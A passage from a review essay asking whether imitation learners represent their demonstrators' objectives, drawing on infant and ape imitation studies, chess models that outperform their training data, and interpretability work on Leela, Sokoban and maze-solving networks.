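But the toys themselves may have suggested the intended act. If beads brush the rim of a cup before falling outside it, a child may notice that beads fit into cups without thinking about what the adult wanted. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, repeated the experiment with 40 infants aged 19 months and added a group for whom a screen hid the adult. These infants saw each toy only before and after the adult handled it. The table shows how often infants performed the intended act.

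| What the infants saw | Meltzoff, within 20 seconds | Huang and colleagues, within 20 seconds | Huang and colleagues, as the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| The toy before and after | Not tested | 48% | 26% |
| The adult handling the toy | 20% | 25% | 12% |

Seeing the toy before and after the act worked nearly as well as seeing failed attempts, but these infants had a different clue because they had seen the finished result, which the failed-attempt group never did. A second experiment, which makes a better comparison, showed infants the relevant parts of each toy touching, with no attempt and no result. They performed the act as often as infants who had seen failed attempts. Infants who had seen failures also usually did something else before they found the right act, which suggests some trial and error.

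Meltzoff used a different control for the influence of the toys. A device with two pincers gripped the dumbbell, pulled, and slipped off the end much as the adult's hand had. Of 30 children who watched a person do this, 18 pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 3 of 30 who watched the machine. Both groups watched closely, so seeing something slip off a dumbbell is not enough to suggest pulling it apart. However, no group saw the machine succeed, so children of this age may be less inclined to copy machines, whether or not they think machines have aims.

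*CogToM* (2026), a set of tests for language models, includes a written version of the task, in which the model reads about a failed action and has to identify the intention and carry it out. The written version loses the main advantage of the original, which needed no words. People have written a great deal about trying and failing, so a model could give the right answer by copying what they usually write.

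### An adult with her hands full

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király published the best-known test of a constrained demonstrator in 2002. An adult switched on a lamp by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Some 14-month-olds saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her do it while pretending to be cold and holding a blanket round herself with both hands. When the infants got the lamp a week later, 69% of the hands-free group touched it with their heads, compared with 21% of the other group. All the infants also used their hands.

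Gergely, Bekkering and Király concluded that infants judge whether an action makes sense. On their account, infants copy an adult who uses her head instead of her free hands because they assume she has a reason. If her hands are full, they assume she has no choice, and they can use their own free hands, which is easier. However, the groups were small, with 9 of 13 infants using their heads after watching the adult with free hands and 3 of 14 after watching the adult whose hands were full.

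*Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) points out that an adult wrapped to the neck in a blanket is a strange sight, which may distract infants from what she does with her head. The study first replicated the original result, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were not. In a new condition, the adult wrapped herself up at the start of a five-minute play session, so the infants were used to the blanket before she touched the lamp, and 11 of 15 copied her. If infants were reasoning about constraints, few should have copied her, because her hands were just as occupied and they had had longer to notice it. When distracting red smiley faces were placed beside an adult with free hands, fewer infants copied her (8 of 15), although a difference of that size could be chance.

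Another explanation is that infants lean on the table when they bend forward, and find an action easier to copy when the adult's posture matches their own. In an experiment described in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017), the adult's hands rested on the table but each held a ball. Infants often copied the head touch, as this explanation predicts. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) argues that the results have other explanations, and posture can't account for the infants who were used to the blanket.

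Heimann and colleagues also tested 63 children themselves and found no significant difference between the visible-hands and covered-hands conditions. The adult in their study did not pretend to be cold or otherwise hint at why she had covered her hands. Earlier work had found a much weaker effect when the adult did not speak to or look at the infant, so the missing cues may explain the result. Even so, the effect is too fragile to rely on heavily. Constraining the demonstrator also usually changes what the imitator sees, so a tester needs another condition that changes what the imitator sees without constraining the demonstrator.

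### Steps that do nothing

Older children copy plainly useless actions, a behaviour psychologists call *over-imitation*. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* traces the finding to Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten. They showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, and the children copied steps that had no visible effect on getting it. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps and go straight for the reward. This difference does not by itself show that the apes understand the goal and the children do not.

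But over-imitation increases as children grow up. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, which made it easy to see which steps mattered. The older children copied more of the unnecessary ones. Adults copy useless steps even more faithfully than preschool children, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*. If people over-imitated because they didn't understand the goal, they should do it less as their understanding improved.

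Children may copy an adult's useless actions because they assume that anything an adult does on purpose is necessary, even if they can't see why. *Social Learning in the Real-World* also describes a milder version of this explanation, in which children copy everything at first and drop the useless parts with experience. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes another explanation, that children want to belong and so act like the person they are watching. Under any of these explanations, a child can be pursuing the reward and have a further reason to copy actions that don't help to get it.

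An ape wants food before any demonstration begins, so when it leaves out useless steps, it shows that it has an aim of its own, but not that it worked out the demonstrator's. A cloned policy learns to copy useless steps along with useful ones, so copying them is not evidence that it lacks an objective.

### Choosing whom to copy

People sometimes work out a demonstrator's objective before deciding whether to copy the demonstrator. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023), 150 adults moved around a grid collecting coloured gems for points. Each participant first watched two simulated agents, one that valued the gems as the participant did and one that valued them differently. When participants could no longer see where the gems were, 63 of 72 took the path of the agent that shared their values. When the gems were new and of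 unknown value, 50 of the 72 followed that agent in one level and 55 did in the next.

Simple rules such as "follow whoever went for my best gem, and stay with them" would explain this. The other 78 participants had a harder task. They saw two new agents, one of which made the same choices as the agent that shared their values, and had to decide which to follow among gems of unknown value. They had never seen either new agent choose among gems whose value they knew. In the first such level, 52 of 78 followed the right one, but in the second only 41 did, which is no better than chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that some participants were curious about the gem they had not yet tried. Only 16 of the 78 mentioned transferring their trust from one agent to another. The evidence that people infer shared objectives is therefore weakest in the part of the experiment that best excludes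 the simpler rules.

### The logical problem

The same difficulty has divided researchers who study whether apes understand other minds. Suppose a low-ranking chimpanzee leaves food alone when a dominant one can see it, but takes it when a barrier blocks the dominant's view. The low-ranking chimpanzee may represent what the dominant sees, or it may follow a rule about observable things, such as "leave food alone if a dominant has faced it with nothing in between".

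*Snipping or Editing?* sets out the two hypotheses as causal chains. In the mindreading hypothesis, the dominant's behaviour leads the subordinate to form beliefs about that behaviour, then to form beliefs about the dominant's mind, and then to act. The behaviour-reading hypothesis removes only the beliefs about the mind. Nobody can observe a mind directly, so even a mindreader has to start from observable cues. A behaviour-reader that responds to the same cues could therefore pass any test that a mindreader would pass. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk pressed this objection, which became known as the *logical problem*. According to a review in American Scientist, the philosopher Robert Lurz examined the main experiments and found that none solved it. The argument resembles Anderson's about mental images, except that the rival hypothesis here removes a stage instead of translating it.

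The proposed goggles test is meant to remove the cues. An ape puts on two pairs of goggles that look different from the outside, and finds that it can see through only one of them. It then meets people wearing the goggles and has to judge which of them can see. Because the ape has never watched anyone else wear either pair, it has no learned rule about how wearers behave and can rely only on its own experience of seeing or not seeing through the goggles.

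Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, gave chimpanzees experience of objects that were either opaque or see-through. In the test, both kinds looked opaque from where the chimpanzee stood, so it had to rely on its earlier experience to judge what a human could see. The chimpanzees used this experience when competing with the human for food, but not when tested on whether they would follow the human's gaze. In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, apes learned whether they could see through a new kind of barrier, then watched a film in which an actor went behind it while someone moved an object. The apes' expectations about where the actor would look for the object depended on their own experience of the barrier. Not every species passes this type of test; dogs failed one, as the title of *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel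 barriers* indicates.

These results exclude many rules about cues, but a behaviour-reader could still pass. An ape may learn that it can't find things when this barrier is in the way, and expect the same of others. That rule links its own behaviour to someone else's without any reference to seeing. Povinelli and Henley (2020) raise a related doubt about tests of higher-order reasoning in animals. Researchers assume that a task is familiar enough for the animal to understand, yet new enough that only higher-order reasoning will solve it, but Povinelli and Henley argue that nobody has a principled way to strike this balance.

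One reply is that the problem is not special to minds. Halina (2015), who accepts the positive results, argues in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology* that experimenters test for mindreading in many different circumstances, chosen so that no single observable cue is present whenever the other animal can see. An animal that only read behaviour would need a separate rule for each circumstance, or some way of combining them. The results could still have another explanation, but that is only ordinary underdetermination, which is also what Pylyshyn said of Anderson's argument. This is a good reply if the circumstances are varied and the animal has not had time to learn the rules separately, both of which researchers can check.

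The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the two sides disagree about words as well as evidence, because they don't share criteria for what counts as a representation. He says they should either agree on criteria or stop using the term. Suppose an ape has an internal state that is active whenever another animal can see the food, whatever the cues, and that guides what the ape does next. Some researchers would call this a representation of seeing, and others would call it a sophisticated summary of cues. More experiments of the same kind won't settle this, just as they won't settle whether the comparison rule represents an objective.

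### Chess models that beat their teachers

A machine can correct its demonstrators' mistakes without inferring what they want. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games. The networks saw the moves and each game's outcome, but not the players' ratings or the rules. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Higher ratings mean stronger players. The first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did not surpass its players.

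Suppose many weak players face the same position. Forty per cent find the best move, and the rest divide evenly among six bad ones, so each bad move gets 10%. A perfect imitator predicts these percentages, and if it picks its moves at random in the same proportions, it plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an imitator can never beat its best demonstrator, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

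Engineers usually make a network favour its likelier outputs by lowering a setting called the *temperature*, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of ¼, the best move in this example has a probability of

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 6 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.98.

The imitator now plays the best move 98% of the time, although no player did so more than 40% of the time. The lower temperature makes its choice of move close to a majority vote among the players. Their mistakes are spread over many different moves, while their good moves coincide, so the best move usually gets the most votes.

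Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator can beat even a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes acts at random. Suppose the cheese-seeking planner makes a random move 30% of the time. It still makes its intended move 77.5% of the time, since a random move is sometimes the intended one, and it makes each other move 7.5% of the time. A table that counts the moves in each of the 600 situations and stores the most common one will soon match a flawless planner, although it contains no objective.

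The details of the chess results fit this explanation. The networks improved only at low temperatures. For the 1000 network, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised its rate of choosing the best move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if voting removes occasional blunders. In positions that came up often, players rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than weaker players did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a stronger player who makes random errors, so voting has less to correct. One gap in the explanation is that most chess positions are unique after about the fifteenth move, so there are usually no votes to count for the exact position and the network must be generalising from similar ones.

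Later work has found more signs of averaging. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that predicts human chess moves and systematically underpredicts blunders, because a sensible move is usually more likely than any particular blunder. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on text from simulated experts who described fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model got more than 80% right, because each expert made different errors.

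Abreu and colleagues identify two other ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. It can benefit when experts mostly write about what they know, because their correct answers then outnumber other people's mistakes on each subject. It can also combine facts that no single expert knew all of. Neither requires the model to infer what the experts want.

An imitator that copies mistakes may also represent more than its behaviour shows. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the moves of players at whatever rating the user selects. They chose positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. At the lowest ratings it found that move 14.4% of the time. After they retrained only its final layer to choose the best move, it did so 82.8% of the time in positions it had not trained on. The earlier layers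 already held the information needed to find the best move, and the network used it differently when imitating a weak player. Copying a demonstrator's mistakes is therefore poor evidence that an imitator lacks the demonstrator's objective.

### Mistakes that averaging cannot correct

To exclude averaging, a tester needs mistakes that most demonstrators share. Suppose 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% avoid it with the same good move. At a temperature of ¼, an imitator that averages falls into the trap

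0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) ≈ 84%

of the time, so it does worse than the players. An imitator that evaluates outcomes, and is skilled enough to see the trap, should do better than they do. The two explanations now predict opposite results.

The good move must also be rare among all the demonstrators, including the strongest, in the tested position and in similar ones. Otherwise the imitator may have learned it from a few experts or from similar positions. But the training data must still contain evidence of the demonstrators' aim, such as their successes elsewhere, or the imitator cannot infer it. The tester must also check separately that the imitator can find the right action.

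Suppose that whenever the cheese is in the top row, a faulty planner goes to the cell below it. The tester leaves the top right corner out of training and then puts the cheese there. An imitator that generalises from the nearest examples will go to the cell below the corner. If it goes to the corner instead, it has corrected a mistake that appeared in every similar demonstration. That result would rule out averaging over those examples, but not the comparison rule, which the imitator could have learned from the other rows and which leads to the corner without ranking anything. An imitator that goes to the cell below may still have the objective and also be copying the planner's fault, since its training rewarded it for copying that fault in the rest of the top row.

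Meltzoff's toys differ in how well they meet these conditions. The stick missed the button to the left, to the right and above, so a child who averaged the three misses would bring it down close to the button. Averaging the ways the adult's hands slipped off the dumbbell would still leave it in one piece, so averaging can't explain why 8 of the 10 children who saw the hands slip pulled it apart. The toy itself might explain part of that result, because 6 of the 20 children in the control groups pulled it apart too.

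## Evidence from inside trained networks

To find out whether a neural network represents its demonstrator's objective, researchers can record every activation in it, change any of them and run the network again, though what they learn depends on the method. Meltzoff had no such way to check whether the children who pulled the dumbbell apart represented what the adult wanted.

### Reading activations with a probe

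Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the grid imitator encodes where the cheese is. The researcher runs the imitator in many situations, each time recording one layer's activations and the cheese's cell. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the cell from the activations, keeping the imitator's weights fixed, and measures the probe's accuracy in situations not used to train it.

Most probes are linear. Each possible answer *k* has its own list of weights *w*ₖ, and the probe gives that answer the score

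*w*ₖ · *g*,

which means multiplying each activation in *g* by its weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

A probe can be accurate even if the layer does not encode the answer in a readable form, because the probe may have learned to work the answer out. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to guard against this. Suppose the grid has walls, and the question is whether a layer encodes the second step of the mouse's route. For the control task, the researcher assigns a random direction to each of the 600 placements of mouse and cheese, regardless of the walls, and trains a second probe of the same design to predict these directions. They played no part in the network's training, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the list. If it predicts them as accurately as the first probe predicts the real second steps,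 the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the layer encodes those steps.

Researchers also train the same probe on the raw input, or on a copy of the network with random weights. If the probe does much better on the trained network than on these, training must have made the answer easier to read. Even then, the probe meets only Harding's information criterion.

### Changing activations

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information stored at a particular place in it. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, such as a grid with the cheese to the mouse's right and the same grid with the cheese to its left. The researcher then runs the network on the first input again, but replaces the activations at that place with those from the second input. If the mouse now goes left, the network uses what it stores there to choose its move. *Ablation*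 is a cruder version that sets the activations to zero or to their average.

*Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a network's activations. The vector can be the probe's weights for an answer, which raise the probe's score for that answer, or the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the grid. Since any large disturbance may change what a network does, careful experimenters also add random vectors of the same size and check that these have less effect.

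Patching and steering can meet Harding's criterion of use, but a program that flees from the cheese would also respond if someone patched the cheese's location. To test whether a state serves as a goal, the researcher can try to swap one goal for another. Suppose an imitator has learned from a planner that goes for cheese when a lamp is on and for nuts when it is off. The researcher patches activations from a lamp-off run into a lamp-on run. If the patched activations encode the goal, the imitator should head for the nuts from any starting cell and take the best remaining route if its way is blocked.

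A network with two separate sets of rules could also pass this test, if the patched activations switched it from one set to the other. A harder test for such a network would be to set the activations halfway between the two goals. A network that ranks outcomes might then produce a sensible compromise that never occurred in training, such as going for the nuts only when they are much closer.

### Chess networks that copy an engine

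In chess, imitators can be trained on a demonstrator that is certainly a planner. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations and estimates the chance of winning. They had it spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations covering about 530 million positions.

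A chess network with 270 million parameters, the largest in its study, reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so a lookup table could not have done this.

However, this network learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations, not its moves. It receives a position and one possible move, and predicts the chance of winning after that move. A short program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. The whole system therefore ranks its options by construction, as IMPLANT does. Ruoss and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary behavioural cloning by training networks of 9 million parameters on three targets. The ratings in this table are relative to the cloned network.

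| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Matches Stockfish's best move | Rating, same number of games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| The value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| The best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games provide about 30 times as many examples of move values as of best moves. With equal numbers of examples, both value networks are still about 250 Elo points stronger than the cloned network, which corresponds to scoring about 80% against it.

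Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the cloned network did worse mainly because its data contained only the best move and nothing about how good the others were. They expect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all the moves would largely close the gap. The value networks also run once for each legal move, while the cloned network runs only once per turn. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap to having an objective.

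Even the value networks did not learn quite the same objective as Stockfish. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports how many moves away the mate is. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five looked equally good in the training data. As a result, a network in a winning position sometimes switched between different ways of winning and ended up with a draw. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network gave all five a winning chance above 99%. The network does rank outcomes, but its ranking does not distinguish faster mates from slower ones, as Stockfish's does.

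None of these results comes from examining the networks' internals. The cloned network could be choosing its moves using many learned patterns that link positions to moves. The value networks could likewise be making their predictions using patterns that link positions to percentages, without any look-ahead, although the program around them would still rank the moves.

Others have looked inside networks that learned from records of games. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes work by Adam Karvonen on Chess-GPT, which learned only from lists of moves but represents the board and uses this representation in its computations. The same paper mentions a component of Maia-3, a small chess network, that suppresses "aimless" knight moves. Both findings concern what information a network holds and how it uses it, but neither requires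 the network to represent an objective. The Maia-3 component, for example, could apply a rule against certain kinds of knight move without comparing where the moves lead.

### Look-ahead in Leela

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network's *policy* output gives each legal move a probability, which guides the search. Leela's developers train this output to match how often the search visited each move, so the policy imitates a planner. Leela is not a pure imitator, though, because a second output, the *value*, learns from the results of games to predict whether a game will end in a win, a draw or a loss. The two outputs share most of the network, so information about the objective could have entered through the value output.

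*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy output of a chess network without any search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it learned from searches by an earlier network. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to look for information about particular moves.

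Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both players' moves. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time.

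In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, reduced them by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

They also found that a component in layer 12, an *attention head*, carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Cutting only the head's connection between these two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting its other 4,095 connections between squares. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

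These results meet the information and use criteria for future moves. They do not show that Leela encodes an objective, because a future move is part of a plan and an objective is a standard for choosing between plans. A network could have learned thousands of patterns such as "when a knight sacrifice on g6 opens this file, follow it with a rook on h4". Each pattern would supply the first and third moves together. The probe would detect the third move, and damaging its representation would weaken the pattern and make the first move less likely, even though the network had not compared any outcomes.

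One of their experiments comes closer to testing whether Leela evaluates consequences. In puzzles that continue past the third move, they blocked the heads that seem to compute where the moved piece could go next. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. So where the piece can go after the third move affects the choice of the first, as we would expect if Leela evaluated consequences. But a stored pattern could also include a check on where the piece can go.

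Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined whether Leela compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues did not test. In 609 puzzles where Leela gave two lines roughly equal probability, patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely. This is consistent with Leela comparing the lines, but the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. If a separate pattern supports each move, weakening one pattern raises the probability of the other move even if Leela never compares where the lines lead.

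Cruz also found faint information about moves as far ahead as the seventh. The head in layer 12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another head mattered more when it did not, so the processing depends partly on how a line ends. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot show whether Leela plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

### When the evaluation and the move disagree

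Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. The winning move was usually a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced it with a quieter move.

Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Cutting the connection in layer 12 still made the winning move less likely. The training target was not at fault either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data, 93.1% of its visits on average went to the winning move.

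They suspected that the network generally preferred safe play, which is sensible in most positions. To test this, they steered the network to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same steering fixed 519 failures and caused 129 new ones.

When Sandmann and colleagues applied Leela's value output to the positions after the two moves, it rated the winning move's position higher in 97.0% of these puzzles. The network can therefore evaluate the outcomes correctly, but its policy output favours the worse move. The value output evaluates one position at a time, and nothing makes the policy output use its evaluations of the positions after each possible move. A researcher who examined only the value output would conclude that Leela ranks outcomes by the chance of winning. To establish that an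 imitator represents an objective, the researcher must also show that its evaluations determine its actions.

None of these experiments swapped Leela's goal. A researcher could train one network on two engines, one playing to win and the other to lose, with a signal indicating which engine was playing. Patching the activations for that signal might then redirect the same look-ahead towards the opposite result. If this worked in unfamiliar positions, it would be much better evidence of an objective than another probe for future moves.

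### Plans in Sokoban networks

The clearest examples of internal plans come from networks trained by reinforcement learning, which received rewards during training and had no demonstrator to copy. Studying these networks can show what an internal plan looks like and how to detect it, but not how often imitation produces one.

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays on an 8 by 8 grid with four boxes. The network has three layers and repeats its computation three times before each move.

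Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Another set predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto each square. Each probe had only 160 weights, 32 for each of four directions and 32 for "never". The probes predicted much more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw input. Drawn on the board, the predictions form connected arrows that lead from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the extra computation made the plan more accurate.

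They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' weights to the network's activations to mark the squares of the short route as "never" and point the network towards the long one. The table shows how often it then solved the level by the long route.

| Route altered | Vector added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
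| Player's | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | From random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | From random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network encodes a plan and uses it. Bush and colleagues also steered the network towards good plans in levels it normally fails, and report that its behaviour again responded as expected. This resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, in which correcting an internal error should improve the output.

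But the interventions changed the route and not the goal, since the network still pushed every box onto a target. Redrawing the arrows in the arrow-passing program to make a detour to the cheese would likewise change the mouse's route, even though the program does not rank outcomes.

To find out whether the Sokoban network ranks its plans, researchers had to work out how it builds them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network of the same design encodes its moves about 50 steps ahead. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced much of the network's planning method through its weights.

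The network's activations are arranged in *channels*, each with one number per square. Many channels each represent a single direction of movement. To check this interpretation, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels to make the network choose a different move. This worked 86.3% of the time for the channels that track boxes, compared with 82.5% for edits based on earlier probes. For the channels that track the player, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. The earlier probes had given some weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. An accurate probe can therefore still lead researchers to the wrong activations.

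The network extends routes square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along it and can erase it. Where two routes leave the same square, the direction with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

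They compare the strength of these activations to a value function, which estimates how good each action is, and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Their argument has some merit because routes compete and the network prunes the bad ones, which the arrow-passing program does not do. This is the best evidence of evaluation in any of the networks discussed here.

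It is less clear what the network evaluates. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its activations do not reflect the length of a route at all. This is surprising because each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points in training, so a longer route should have a lower value. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The arrow-passing program finds shortest routes for much the same reason. So the network's behaviour shows a preference for fewer steps that its route values do not contain.

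A program without an objective could come close to reproducing these findings. It would pass arrows from both ends, delete any chain of arrows that reached a dead end, and keep whichever complete route appeared first. Whether that program differs in kind from the network depends on whether deleting dead ends counts as evaluating outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues require an explicit objective function, and a strength that spreads along a route but does not reflect the route's length is at best a partial one.

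### A maze network with a movable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came closer to changing a target. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which was trained by reinforcement learning with the cheese always in the top-right 5 by 5 region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

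Across about 5,000 mazes, three measures of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for walking distance. A planner whose goal was the cheese would use only the walking distance, so the sight of nearby cheese seems to trigger the behaviour.

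Of 128 channels examined about halfway through the network, 11 were active at the cheese's position. Replacing their activations with those from a maze where the cheese was in a different place changed the network's preferred move in 40% of cases, measured at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Using a maze where the cheese was in the same place changed the move in 11% of cases. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, and the network uses it.

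Next they set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value at a position of their choice. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. Sending it to some positions was much harder, especially those far from the path to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

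The edited activation fits Ward's description of a directive representation. It leads the mouse to a particular place, whatever turns the maze requires, and moving the activation changes the destination. No experiment on Leela or the Sokoban networks moved a target in this way. But the edit changed the location where the network detects cheese, and may not have affected whatever makes it approach cheese. Changing the coordinates in the comparison rule would redirect the mouse in the same way.

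Steering gave a similar result. Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if it had not detected the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect. This is surprising if the vector measures how strongly the network is drawn to cheese, unless that attraction was already at its limit.

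They made a second vector from mazes that differed in how far up the mouse could go at the top right. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector, both effects appeared. This is almost a swap of one goal for another, but the vectors could also have changed what the network detects, by hiding the cheese and making the corner look more open.

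A policy without an objective could produce all of this. It would mark the cheese's position, spread directions to the mark outward from there, and follow them if the cheese looked close enough. Otherwise it would keep going up and to the right. Moving the mark would change the destination, and erasing it would send the mouse to the top-right corner. To find evidence against such a policy, a researcher could mark two positions with different strengths and vary the walking distance to each. A network that compares outcomes should take a longer walk to reach the stronger mark, up to a limit that rises with the difference in strength.

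## What combining behavioural and internal evidence adds

When a mouse in a maze fails to reach the cheese, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it was looking for something else or was mistaken about where the cheese was. A probe that reads the mouse's internal map of the maze can help, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may make sense given that map. Arghal and colleagues applied this idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, examining its behaviour and its activations on the same task.

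### A language model in a grid

The model received a grid as text, with one symbol for each cell, and replied with a single move. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and in layout from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two cells. The model always chose a best move on open floors, but only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then mirrored, rotated and transposed each grid, and swapped the start with the goal, all of which kept the shortest route the same length. Across 300 pairs of grids, neither the success rate nor the accuracy of the moves changed significantly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the statistical test detects a consistent change in one direction. If the grids were random, a bias towards one corner would help after a rotation about as often as it hurt.

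In another test, some grids required the model to collect a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. In grids with a key but no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt also explained how keys and doors work, which may have made the key seem important. The behaviour fits an extra objective, a habit or a false belief that there was a door. The probes could not distinguish between these explanations because they had no category for keys or doors.

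These probes used activations from just before the model began to reason, and classified each cell as wall, open floor, goal or the model's own position. A small nonlinear network classified about 70% of cells correctly, compared with 20% to 39% for linear probes, depending on grid size. The nonlinear probe labelled the goal's cell correctly in 83% to 99% of cases, but often labelled neighbouring cells as the goal too. In the largest grids, only 7% of the cells it labelled as the goal were correct. Its single best prediction was still less than two steps from the goal on average.

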